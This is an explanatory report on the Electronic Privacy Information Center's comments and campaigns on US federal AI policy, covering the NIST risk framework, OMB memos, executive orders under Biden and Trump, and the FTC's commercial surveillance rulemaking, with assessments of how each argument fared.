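# EPIC's advocacy on federal AI policy: NIST, OMB, the White House and Congress

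## EPIC, its demands and the change in White House AI policy

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), founded in 1994, is a public interest research centre in Washington, D.C., that works on privacy and civil liberties. It publishes research, brings lawsuits and writes to government bodies. Alan Butler is its executive director and president. Since at least 2020, EPIC has pressed the federal government to put binding limits on artificial intelligence, especially the automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a public benefit or a prison sentence. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it has also sought limits on chatbots and image generators.

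EPIC lobbies bodies with very different powers. Only Congress can pass statutes, which bind companies and outlast a change of president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's own office, issues memos that federal agencies must follow. Those memos apply to private contractors only once agencies write the terms into procurement rules or contracts, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance, including a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president but has no power to bind anyone.

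EPIC's usual instrument is the comment, a written submission to an agency that has asked for public views on a draft, a proposed rule or a question. How much a comment can achieve depends on what the agency is doing. An agency writing a binding rule must respond to significant objections, and a court may throw the rule out if it does not. An agency requesting information has no such duty. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that officials would not answer individual submissions and would not treat any response as a binding commitment to pursue the ideas in it. A comment may also be one of thousands. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses to a single 2025 request about the administration's AI plans. A comment does put an argument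 on the public record, where officials, journalists and congressional staff can pick it up. But if a policy later resembles what EPIC asked for, that alone is weak evidence that EPIC caused it.

### What EPIC asks for

EPIC made its case most compactly in the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework*, which it published with Accountable Tech and AI Now in August 2023. Accountable Tech campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and AI Now is a research institute. The month before, Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to voluntary safety commitments, including letting independent experts test their systems. In CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public*, Ben Winters of EPIC described the framework's aim as reversing the premise that companies can regulate themselves.

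The three groups want regulators to start with existing laws. Civil rights, fair housing and equal credit statutes apply to discrimination by software as well as by people. The FTC can pursue false claims about AI products, and it has forced companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. The groups also want policymakers to clarify that Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what other people post, does not cover text that a company's own chatbot generates.

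Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC then call for new laws with bright-line rules, which are simple enough that a breach is easy to spot. They would ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring and fully automated hiring or firing. They would impose strict data minimization, under which a company may collect and use only the personal data it needs for the purpose at hand. They would also bar the dominant cloud providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) from owning large commercial AI products. They object to regimes that rely mainly on audits, especially audits that a company runs itself or pays a contractor to run, because large firms can handle the paperwork, small firms struggle with it, and the regulator ends up with little it can enforce.

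The most demanding part of the scheme would shift the burden of proof to companies. Today an injured person or an understaffed agency usually has to show that a system did harm. The groups would require the company to show, before release, that it had looked for foreseeable harms, dealt with them where it could, and built something that works as advertised. After release, the system would undergo yearly civil rights and privacy assessments, with outside auditors who have full access to it. Their model is drug approval, where only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market.

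The groups stop short of calling for an "FDA for AI", and Winters told CyberScoop that the coalition was not endorsing a new regulator. But the proposal has companies publishing their documentation in a federal database "upon approval", and without a new regulator it is unclear who would give that approval. Deciding what must be shown about a general-purpose language model is also much harder than for a hiring tool, because nobody can list all the model's uses in advance. The groups accept that different systems need different tests, but they leave it to others to define them.

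The evidence of harm comes largely from two EPIC reports on generative AI, the systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Harms*, worked through scams and disinformation, harassment and deepfakes, opaque data collection, data security, intellectual property, climate, labour and market concentration. Some of their cases are quite specific:

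- The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested Google's Bard chatbot on 100 common conspiracy theories, and Bard produced text based on 78 of them without context.
- The news site CNET issued corrections to 41 of 77 stories that it had written with an AI tool.
- A chatbot put a law professor on a list of scholars who had sexually harassed someone, though no such allegation existed.
- Fraudsters used AI-generated voices to persuade people that a relative was in jail and needed bail money.

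The fraud totals are weaker evidence. Fergusson and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers lost $39.5 billion to scam calls in 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November of that year. The figure shows the size of a problem that AI might worsen, but is little guide to how much AI had already added. Fergusson and colleagues acknowledge mixing documented harms with anticipated ones, and they set aside "existential" risk as speculative. A year later, *Generating Harms II* (Schroeder and Villegas Bravo, 2024) added harm areas that had become clearer.

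### From the Blueprint to Executive Order 14110

The Biden White House shared much of this outlook. OSTP announced in October 2021 that it would work out what rights people should have in dealing with automated systems, and EPIC co-hosted one of its panels the following month. The result was the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which has five principles:

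- Safe and effective systems: developers test a system before they deploy it and go on monitoring it afterwards.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination: developers check for unequal results across groups and correct them.
- Data privacy: a system collects only the data strictly necessary for its context.
- Notice and explanation: people learn that an automated system affected a decision about them, and why.
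- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people can turn to a human being when the system fails them or when they want to opt out.

The AI Bill of Rights was not legally binding. Winters (2022), in *AI Bill of Rights Provides Actionable Instructions for Companies, Agencies, and Legislators*, quoted OSTP's disclaimer that the text does not "create any legal right, benefit, or defense" and promised that EPIC would keep pushing for laws. In EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022), Butler called the principles "a significant step" and said the administration now had to put them into practice, including in the government's own systems.

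In July 2023, when OSTP asked for views on national AI priorities, Winters and his colleague Grant Fergusson wrote in EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) that voluntary frameworks "are not sufficient, by themselves". They argued that a company keeps the profit from releasing a product early, while much of the damage falls on other people and is hard to price, so one that weighs only its own gains will release too soon. They asked for mandatory testing, regular AI impact assessments (documented reviews of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards), transparency requirements and limits on data use. They also wanted the government to prohibit any system that failed minimum standards of accuracy, safety and non-discrimination.

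Much of the submission deals with how the government itself uses, funds and evaluates AI. EPIC wanted a public portal describing every AI system that agencies were using, buying or considering, with yearly validation studies. It cited the Department of Justice's admission to Senator Ron Wyden that the department had no records of which of its grants had paid for predictive policing. EPIC also wanted the government to train and hire people who could audit algorithms, both inside agencies and at the companies that agencies investigate.

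The most practical idea was for OMB to create AI testing and reporting duties by rewriting its guidance on privacy impact assessments, which would not require a vote in Congress. The E-Government Act of 2002 already requires agencies to complete these assessments before they develop or buy technology that handles identifiable information, and agencies must follow OMB's guidance on them. The change would cover only federal agencies' systems that handle personal data, so it could not replace the rules EPIC wanted for companies.

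EPIC repeated the idea in a letter to the White House on 24 October 2023, though the letter was mainly about staff and money. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Executive Order Should Boost Oversight, Privacy Group Urges* (2023), EPIC argued that the government's capacity to protect people from AI should be "commensurate" with its capacity to buy and deploy it. EPIC also asked for more readable AI use case inventories, the lists agencies publish of the AI systems they use. Critics had faulted the inventories for errors and poor formatting, as FedScoop's *Privacy group pushes Biden administration on AI resources for agencies* noted.

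Six days later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. *What Does Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Actually Say?* (Williams, 2023) shows that most of the order consisted of instructions to agencies, such as to write guidance, file reports, hire specialists and appoint a chief AI officer. The main duty on companies was based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute. Developers of powerful foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, had to tell the government when they were training one and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Biden also told OMB to seek public input on revising its privacy guidance under the E-Government Act, which is close to what EPIC had proposed. The letter sent six days before the signing is very unlikely to have prompted that instruction,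 but the July submission might have.

EPIC (2023) called the order "landmark". In the same statement, Butler said that without a strong privacy law, which only Congress could pass, there would be "no meaningful limits" on how companies collect and use data for AI. The worry about resources also proved justified. By January 2024 agencies were short of money to carry out the order, and Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) reported that industry was complaining too. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who chaired the relevant spending subcommittee, called $10 million "a reasonable start", but an executive at TechNet, a technology trade group, called it "inadequate".

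### The Trump administration's case

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order was one of 78 entries on the document's list, and the opening statement of reasons covers diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy but not AI.

Trump gave his reasons for the change in AI policy three days later in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told his advisers to produce an action plan within 180 days and to review everything that agencies had done under Order 14110, and he gave OMB 60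 days to revise its AI memos. He did not estimate the cost of the earlier policies. He later described Order 14110 as an attempt "to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the December order on state AI laws.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In it, the White House argues that rivals are racing to exploit AI, that whoever leads will gain economically and militarily, and that rules written this early will slow American companies down. Construction Dive quoted the plan's line that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, stressed innovation, infrastructure and global partnerships in a statement to the press, and added that the country must "avoid Orwellian uses of AI", News From The States reported.

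EPIC objected in particular to two instructions in the AI Action Plan. OMB was to work with agencies so that they would consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and the FTC was to review Biden-era enforcement actions and set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Butler called the plan "yet another gift to Big Tech" in EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025).

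That September, OSTP followed the plan's instruction to ask the public which federal rules hinder AI, and made a more careful version of the administration's argument. It wrote that most existing rules were written for decisions that a person makes, explains and answers for. Medical device rules, for example, were written for products that change in discrete updates, so they fit badly with a diagnostic tool that updates continuously. Some rules only need to be applied flexibly, through waivers or pilot programmes, while others are unclear or may need to be changed by Congress. OSTP also conceded that the benefits of AI could not come through "complete de-regulation". This argument is much stronger than the talk of dominance, because an official can accept all of it and still want the public to have as much protection as before.

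### EPIC's reply, and whether it holds

In its October 2025 comment, EPIC asked OSTP to withdraw the request. EPIC argued that the government has long regulated drugs, aircraft and consumer products for safety, and that AI should get no "special pass". It listed harms that the request had left out: biased decisions in housing and criminal justice, prices based on surveillance of customers, and teenagers who had died by suicide after conversations with companion chatbots. EPIC added that if older laws were written without AI in mind, that was a reason for more protection.

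Business groups responded very differently to the same request. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, commended OSTP and strongly supported the Action Plan. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) argued that technology-neutral statutes already deal with most AI harms. EPIC agrees that those statutes apply to AI, and its first demand is that they be enforced, but the two sides disagree about whether they are enough.

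EPIC also complained that OSTP had asked only which laws are obstacles, not which ones people need. The complaint is mostly fair, but OSTP did ask what standards or guidance would help where existing rules are unclear. In 2023, EPIC had itself told OSTP that companies willing to behave responsibly "do not know what is required". By demanding withdrawal, EPIC missed a chance to press a request it had already made.

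EPIC also made an argument aimed at business, writing that removing the few existing protections "effectively punishes" companies that tried to enter the market responsibly. If the government drops a legal duty, a company that spent money reviewing its duties and building carefully has wasted that money and is behind a rival that did neither. EPIC did not name a company in this position or a rule whose removal would put one there.

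Order 14110 would be a poor example. It placed few duties on companies, so revoking it can have wasted little private spending, and the revocation did not by itself undo what agencies had done under it. Brookings found that OMB's replacement memos of April 2025 kept testing, impact assessments and monitoring for the government's most consequential systems, and concluded that agencies' earlier investments in AI governance would stay worthwhile. (That was in May, before the Action Plan.)

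The argument is stronger for the sector rules that OSTP was asking about. A company that had taken a diagnostic tool through full review would have reason to resent a competitor that got a waiver. But money already spent is a bad reason to keep a rule. Every repeal wastes somebody's past compliance costs, and it also saves the company that complied money from then on. Whether the rule should stay depends on how much harm it will prevent and how much compliance will cost.

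EPIC would do better to argue that if companies come to expect Washington to drop its rules every few years, they will have more reason to wait than to comply, and the next rule will work less well. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, made a related point in Engadget's *Everyone's a loser in Trump's AI Action Plan*, saying the plan would leave states and technology companies in "extraordinary regulatory uncertainty". Arguing for stability is awkward for EPIC, though, because its proposal to bar dominant cloud providers from owning large AI products would upset investments that were lawful when the companies made them.

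EPIC's comment left out the best support for the argument, which is the Action Plan's instruction to the FTC. If the FTC sets aside an order against a company that broke the law, that company is freed from a burden it deserved, while a competitor that always obeyed the law gets nothing. EPIC had criticized the instruction in July for putting business interests ahead of consumer protection. In October, it could have told OSTP that the instruction was unfair to honest businesses too.

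## Voluntary guidance or binding duties: the NIST framework and the OMB memos

EPIC raised whether safeguards should be voluntary or binding with both NIST, which can only advise, and OMB, which can give orders to federal agencies. It asked both for much the same things.

### The NIST framework

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The result, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is for organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions:

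- Govern: the organisation sets policies for AI, decides who is responsible for it and trains its staff.
- Map: it works out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
- Measure: it tests for the risks it has mapped and keeps track of them.
- Manage: it decides which risks to tackle first, and whether to go ahead at all.

A firm buying software to rank job applicants, for example, would put someone in charge of it, list the groups it might disadvantage, compare how often it selects people from each group, and then fix, limit or drop the software. The NIST framework has no penalty for firms that skip these steps.

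EPIC objected to a voluntary framework before NIST had written a draft. In its *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2021), EPIC asked NIST to make the framework mandatory for AI that handles sensitive information or operates in areas such as criminal justice, credit, housing and hiring. It suggested fines, injunctions and outside audits. It also wanted NIST to ban emotion recognition, which infers feelings from faces, and biometric categorization, which infers traits such as sexuality or criminal leanings from physical features. EPIC argued that the science behind both is false, so better engineering cannot fix them.

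NIST could not have done most of this because it is not a regulator and Congress had asked for a voluntary framework. EPIC partly conceded the point, writing that it would be "preferable" for such requirements to come from the legislature.

A year later, *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022), on the second draft, asked NIST to "denounce" the two technologies instead of banning them, but still called for penalties. It also asked for data minimization and for tests of discriminatory effects even where a system uses no data on race. Its example was Meta's advertising software, which had discriminated in housing adverts through proxies such as zip codes. EPIC also wanted NIST to restore specific examples to the framework, after NIST had moved them to an online resource centre. It expected that firms would otherwise either claim compliance wrongly or have to pay consultants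 to explain what compliance meant.

The final framework stayed voluntary and "use-case agnostic", so it does not condemn any particular technology. It describes data minimization as a technique that can help with privacy but does not require it. NIST kept some parts of the draft that EPIC had praised, including the advice to stop developing a system when serious harm is imminent.

Industry groups defend voluntary guidance largely on the grounds that the measurements are immature. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, told NIST in 2024 that the misuse of powerful models could be measured only to a limited extent so far. It wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. Some commenters on OMB's draft memo complained that nobody could exhaustively document hundreds of gigabytes of training data, and that trying might expose trade secrets. It would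 be unfair to fine a company for failing a test on which competent testers disagree, whereas voluntary guidance can recommend a rough method now and replace it later.

EPIC answered that without oversight or liability, companies have little reason to spend money on the framework, and that any of them can falsely claim to follow it. The measurement argument also does not apply to some duties, since a company does not need new science to tell people that it is using AI or to stop collecting data it does not need.

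A company that lies to customers about following the framework already risks a deception case under Section 5. But the FTC would have to prove the claim false, which is hard when a company can carry out the four functions in almost any way it likes. EPIC's modest request for specific examples was therefore more useful than its request for penalties. NIST had the power to provide examples, which would have given the FTC something to compare a company's conduct with.

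### Generative AI and the misuse of models

EPIC filed three more comments with NIST in 2024, after Executive Order 14110 gave the agency new work. In February, EPIC (2024) asked for firmer standards on transparency, accountability and data minimization, and argued that impact assessments and red-teaming should also apply to generative AI. In June, EPIC (2024) urged NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of those already in the framework. It also asked NIST to add data degradation, in which AI-generated material spoils the data used to train later models. The same comment warned against relying on watermarks alone.

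NIST published its generative AI profile that July as a companion to the framework, organized around the same four functions. EPIC wanted this approach, but Biden had already ordered NIST to write a companion document, so EPIC can claim little credit for it. Data degradation is not among the profile's twelve categories of risk.

The third comment concerned draft guidance from NIST's AI Safety Institute on the misuse of "dual-use" foundation models, which are capable enough to help someone carry out harmful acts such as cyberattacks. The draft left bias out of its scope, but EPIC argued that bias and weak privacy are themselves misuse risks. In a membership inference attack, for instance, someone studies a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. If the data came from a clinic's patients, the attacker can learn that a person was a patient there. Developers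 can add random noise to protect people, but EPIC noted that wherever they add it, some attacks remain possible or the model becomes much less accurate. EPIC wanted privacy risks covered under all seven of the draft's objectives.

EPIC's case on privacy is stronger than its case on bias. Extracting personal data is clearly misuse, whereas most of the discrimination that worries EPIC happens when a bank or an employer uses a model as intended. NIST did not change its approach to bias. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) pointed out that NIST's second draft, of January 2025, still did not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. By contrast, the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

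NIST is now revising the framework, according to a notice on its website. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those cuts would undo some of what EPIC liked best, since in 2022 it praised NIST for adding risks to racial equity and the environment. The framework is still non-binding, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry added to the OECD's policy database in May. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, a web page updated on 30 September 2026, still lists a framework team, although an executive order signed the day before directs NIST to use the term "super intelligence" in its communications.

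### What EPIC asked of OMB

OMB's draft memo of November 2023 was much closer to what EPIC wanted. Agencies would have to test rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, assess its impact and monitor it, or stop using it. EPIC supported these requirements in a 36-page comment on 5 December, but feared that agencies and vendors would be tempted to avoid such strong duties by arguing that their systems fell outside the two categories.

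Its best example was software that writes notices to people applying for public benefits. Suppose a caseworker decides every application, and the software only sends letters asking for missing documents. A letter goes out late or names the wrong document, so the applicant misses the deadline and the caseworker rejects the incomplete file, as the rules require. The applicant has lost the benefit because of a software error, even though the caseworker made the decision.

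*Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024) explained that, under the final memo, AI is rights-impacting if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or access to services. The caseworker did not base the rejection on the letter, so an agency could reasonably conclude that the memo did not require it to test the software. The applicant might still have a legal claim over the faulty notice, but only after the damage was done. Many benefit programmes would also fall outside the memo because states run them with federal money, and OMB did not include federal financial assistance.

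EPIC proposed requiring basic practices for every AI use. Agencies already had to review each system to classify it, so with little extra work they could also record its purpose, limits and data, and its operators' training. It is less clear that these records would catch the bad letters, because none of them includes an error rate.

The final memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is better known as M-24-10. OMB answered its commenters on the same day, 28 March 2024, in OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It had received 208 submissions. (Plain-text copies show "2082", because the mark for footnote 2 runs into the number.) EPIC's main requests fared as follows:

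| EPIC's request | OMB's decision |
|---|---|
| Basic practices for every AI use | Declined: minimum practices apply only to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI |
| A bar on emotion recognition, biometric categorization, social scoring and one-to-many facial recognition | Declined, but OMB now presumes that more kinds of biometric identification are rights-impacting |
| Data minimization | Declined as a rule: agencies document the source, preparation and quality of data |
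| Stricter limits on sensitive data | Declined: agencies document their use of data on legally protected groups and control for unlawful discrimination |
| Budget approval tied to compliance | Declined |
| Six items in every inventory | Mostly declined, but agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it |
| Model contract terms | Left to a later memo on procurement |
| No adoption of AI for its own sake | Partly met: agencies decide on evidence whether AI suits a task, but OMB went on promoting its use |
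| Narrow national security exemptions | Declined |

OMB replied to the proposed bans that agencies already had to avoid AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. That lets the agency that wants the tool decide whether it passes the test. But EPIC also overreached by treating all these technologies as beyond repair. For one-to-many facial recognition, which compares a face with a whole database, EPIC cited error rates for people of colour up to 100 times those for people of Eastern European descent. It also cited a NIST study of 189 algorithms, and a co-author of the study warned that it is "usually incorrect to make statements across algorithms". If some algorithms do much better than others, inaccuracy is a poor reason for a permanent ban. EPIC also gave a better reason, which is that these systems search millions of people to find one suspect and would still do so if they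 were more accurate.

EPIC's wording on data minimization was also flawed. Unless a law required otherwise, agencies could use data for AI only as necessary for a lawful purpose "that benefits those to whom the data pertains". Read literally, this would rule out much fraud detection, since investigations rarely benefit the people being investigated. OMB's alternative is weak because an agency can show that its data is accurate and well documented without showing that it needed to collect it.

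EPIC made the request about budgets because it doubted that a memo alone would change much. It had found that the FBI, the Census Bureau and the Postal Service failed to publish privacy impact assessments that the law required. OMB did not name its commenters, but its summary of this proposal repeats EPIC's phrase "directly and solely toward AI risk management", so its staff almost certainly read the comment. OMB thought it neither necessary nor appropriate to commit to such a penalty in advance. It had a point, because an agency that has skipped testing may skip more after losing money.

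For the inventories, EPIC wanted agencies to publish:

- whether they had classified each system as rights-impacting or safety-impacting
- any waivers or extensions, with reasons
- impact assessments
- records of how they built or bought the system, including contracts
- the methods and results of ongoing tests
- reports of errors, bias and other harm

OMB answered that existing laws limit what agencies may publish, for example about police work or identifiable people. This justifies withholding some entries, but it does not explain why an agency should withhold the error rate of an ordinary chatbot.

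OMB's response to EPIC on national security was only partly convincing. EPIC feared that the State Department's Consular Consolidated Database, which supports visa and passport decisions and connects to a facial recognition system, might be entirely exempt because intelligence agencies can also use it. EPIC proposed exempting only the intelligence agencies' own uses and making agencies justify each exemption. OMB replied that statute and Executive Order 14110 prevented it from changing the exemptions. But the order exempts AI "when it is used as a component of a national security system", which leaves some room for EPIC's narrower reading. Even if OMB could not change the exemptions, it could have asked agencies for their reasons for using them.

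### Contracts and compliance plans

EPIC's advice on contracts drew on its review of 621 government AI contracts. It reported that few had strong data protection terms and few required audits, though it gave no exact counts in the comment. It wanted OMB to offer agencies sample terms covering control over data, vendor reporting, and an end date after which the agency could take over the system. Being tied to a bad system is expensive. Michigan, for example, abandoned a $47 million unemployment insurance system after thousands of false fraud accusations, then paid Deloitte $59 million for a replacement.

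EPIC had few good contracts to offer as models. For data, it offered an Illinois contract that gives the state ownership of everything the vendor produces. For audits, it offered a Michigan contract under which the vendor deposits its source code with a third party, who can check that the code matches the software in use. This would help the state keep the system running if the vendor disappeared, but it would not show whether the system wrongly accuses people of fraud. EPIC found no contract language for the handover to an agency. These examples come from state agencies, and a large federal department can probably negotiate stronger terms.

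EPIC joined another comment to OMB on procurement in April 2024. OMB issued its procurement memo, M-24-18, that autumn. Agencies had until 1 December to make contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI comply with M-24-10 or end them.

By then EPIC had begun checking whether agencies were complying. Under M-24-10, agencies had until 23 September 2024 to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI and did not expect to. Tobin-Miyaji, a law fellow at EPIC, looked for plans from 50 agencies and found 31. That is 62 per cent, more than the "about half" she wrote, and some of the other agencies may have needed to publish only a statement.

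The plans often lacked substance. Asked to describe barriers to responsible AI use, the Securities and Exchange Commission said it would set up a working group to identify them. The Social Security Administration did not mention Insight, a tool that helps staff review disability decisions, although a fifth of users in one survey had reported accuracy problems. Tobin-Miyaji was a little harsh in faulting plans for leaving out particular systems, since those belonged in the inventories due that December. But the older inventories were not much help either. The Treasury's entry for one chatbot, for example, did not identify its intended users.

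She welcomed one finding, that many agencies had adopted the NIST framework. This gives EPIC's case mixed support. It shows that organisations will take up voluntary guidance, but these agencies had to satisfy a binding memo and needed a method for doing so. Many of the plans were also so vague that the public could learn very little from an agency's claim to follow the framework, as EPIC had warned in 2022.

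### What the 2025 memos kept

On 3 April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10. A second memo, M-25-22, covered procurement. In a White House (2025) statement, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

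A month earlier, EPIC and more than a dozen other groups had asked OMB to keep the inventories and the minimum practices (EPIC, 2025). They argued that both had a basis in statute and were consistent with an order from Trump's first term, which told agencies to use AI in a way that "fosters public trust".

By that standard they did fairly well. The inventories survived because Congress requires them. OMB merged the two risk categories into one, high-impact AI, and kept some civil rights and privacy safeguards, according to ML Strategies (2025). Axios (2025) reported that AI used in immigration and asylum decisions counts as high-impact, so agencies must test it before deployment, check that data is used appropriately and let people appeal.

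M-24-10 also required agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, and let people choose a human instead where practicable. M-25-21 does not separately require any of these. A right to appeal is less useful to someone who never learns that AI was involved. Brookings was right that most of the management practices carried over, but there was more continuity for the officials running these systems than for the people subject to their decisions.

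There was a reasonable case for simplifying. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had found that agencies and vendors struggled to tell when in a purchase to assess risks. It described the new memo as similar in parts to the old one but more flexible and more dependent on each agency. EPIC sees that flexibility as the problem, given how little many agencies wrote under the stricter rules.

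EPIC's proposals on contracts lasted better. In M-25-22, OMB told agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor and to bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Both rules are close to what EPIC had requested in 2023. They also protect the government's money and bargaining position, which probably helped them survive a change of president. Testing the software behind benefit notices doesn't offer the government those protections. OMB still defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision, so an agency can send out the faulty letters without testing the software that writes them.

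## Rules for companies: the FTC rulemaking and federal privacy bills

OMB's memos do not bind landlords, employers or lenders. Binding them would take a rule from the FTC or a statute from Congress, and EPIC pursued both.

### The road to the FTC's notice

EPIC's campaign at the FTC began in February 2020 with its *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce*. MeriTalk reported that EPIC had already complained to the agency about software that screens job applicants and about secret scores for young athletes. EPIC now wanted general rules based on existing texts such as the OECD's AI principles. But the FTC Act requires such rules to "define with specificity" what is unfair or deceptive, and a principle such as fairness does not specify which practices a company must stop.

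Consumer Reports and EPIC (2022) made a more usable proposal that January, a rule on secondary uses of data, meaning uses that do not directly serve the customer's request. For example, a shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel, but selling that address to a data broker is a secondary use. They preferred that the FTC ban nearly all secondary uses, but said it could instead ban only some, such as behavioural advertising, or make companies honour opt-outs.

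On 22 August 2022 the FTC published *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security*, which contained 95 questions but no rule. The questions covered how companies collect, use and sell personal data, including how common algorithmic discrimination is and what to do about it.

EPIC wanted a rule largely because it would let the FTC seek penalties for a company's first privacy violation. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, as Davisson (2022) explained in *A Look at EPIC’s Report to the FTC on Commercial Surveillance*. Twitter, for instance, paid $150 million in 2022 for targeting adverts with phone numbers it had collected for security, but it was already under an FTC order from an earlier case.

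Getting there is slow. The FTC must:

1. publish an advance notice and invite comments
2. publish a proposed rule with its reasons, the alternatives and a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, having found reason to believe that the practice is prevalent
3. take more comments and offer an informal hearing, where parties may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts
4. publish the final rule with a final analysis, and defend it if anyone sues.

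Congress added procedural safeguards after a burst of FTC rulemaking in the 1970s, and courts enforce them. Orrick (2026) described two recent rulings in which the Eighth Circuit threw out the FTC's 2024 rule on subscriptions because the agency had skipped the preliminary analysis, and the Fifth Circuit threw out a rule on car dealers because the agency had skipped the advance notice.

### The unfairness test and EPIC's comment

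Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it meets all three parts of a test:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

EPIC answered the notice on 21 November 2022 with *Disrupting Data Abuse*, a comment of about 230 pages (Baumohl, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022). It listed the practices that EPIC wanted the FTC to declare unlawful and applied the test to each. Three of its proposals matter most for AI.

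The first was data minimization, which would make it unfair for a company to collect, use, transfer or keep personal data beyond what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the data, consistent with what consumers expect. A map app could use someone's location to give directions, and perhaps to show adverts for nearby businesses, but could not pass it to third parties that build profiles. EPIC argued that small harms to millions of people add up to a large injury, that consumers cannot easily avoid tracking because most of it is invisible, and that contextual adverts, which match the page and not the person, provide much the same benefits.

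Tying the rule to people's expectations is a weakness, because they come to expect tracking as they get used to it, and the rule would then permit more of it. The version that Consumer Reports and EPIC had preferred in January, a ban with listed exceptions, avoids this problem.

The second proposal would require a company to show that an automated decision-making system was "effective, accurate, and free from impermissible bias" before using it on consumers. The company would also have to disclose the system's purpose, logic, inputs and data sources, and publish yearly studies of its accuracy and its effects on different groups. EPIC wanted an outright ban on commercial emotion recognition and one-to-many facial recognition.

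EPIC's best evidence was a study of a sepsis prediction tool sold by Epic, an unrelated health software company. In a test on more than 27,000 patients at a Michigan hospital, the tool missed 67% of those who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. EPIC also reported that the tool was 63% accurate, against an advertised 76–83%. Those figures actually measure how often a model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it. Random guessing would score 50%, which makes the tool's 63% look even worse.

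The third proposal would make it unfair to discriminate by race, sex, disability or other protected characteristics when offering goods or services. EPIC wanted the rule to cover disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without anyone intending it. Civil rights statutes already forbid much of this discrimination in housing, jobs and credit, but they arguably do not cover a phone whose speech recognition works worse for Black customers than for others who paid the same price.

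### A tenant-screening score

Suppose a woman applies for a flat, and the landlord buys a score that a screening company's software calculates from eviction records, credit history and criminal records. A former landlord filed to evict her but dropped the case. The software counts the filing against her, and she is turned down.

Her injury is the loss of a home and probably an application fee, and the next landlord may buy the same score. She could not reasonably have avoided this, because she did not choose the screening company and could not see how it treated the dropped case. The Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a notice after the rejection and lets her dispute errors, but by then someone else may have the flat. The record of the case is also not an error, because the landlord did file it.

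The third part is the hardest. Screening helps landlords avoid tenants who will not pay, which may keep deposits and rents down for everyone else. EPIC argued that the FTC need only weigh the benefits of using automated decisions without testing or disclosure, not the benefits of automated decisions in general. EPIC could find only two such benefits: companies deploy faster and save money.

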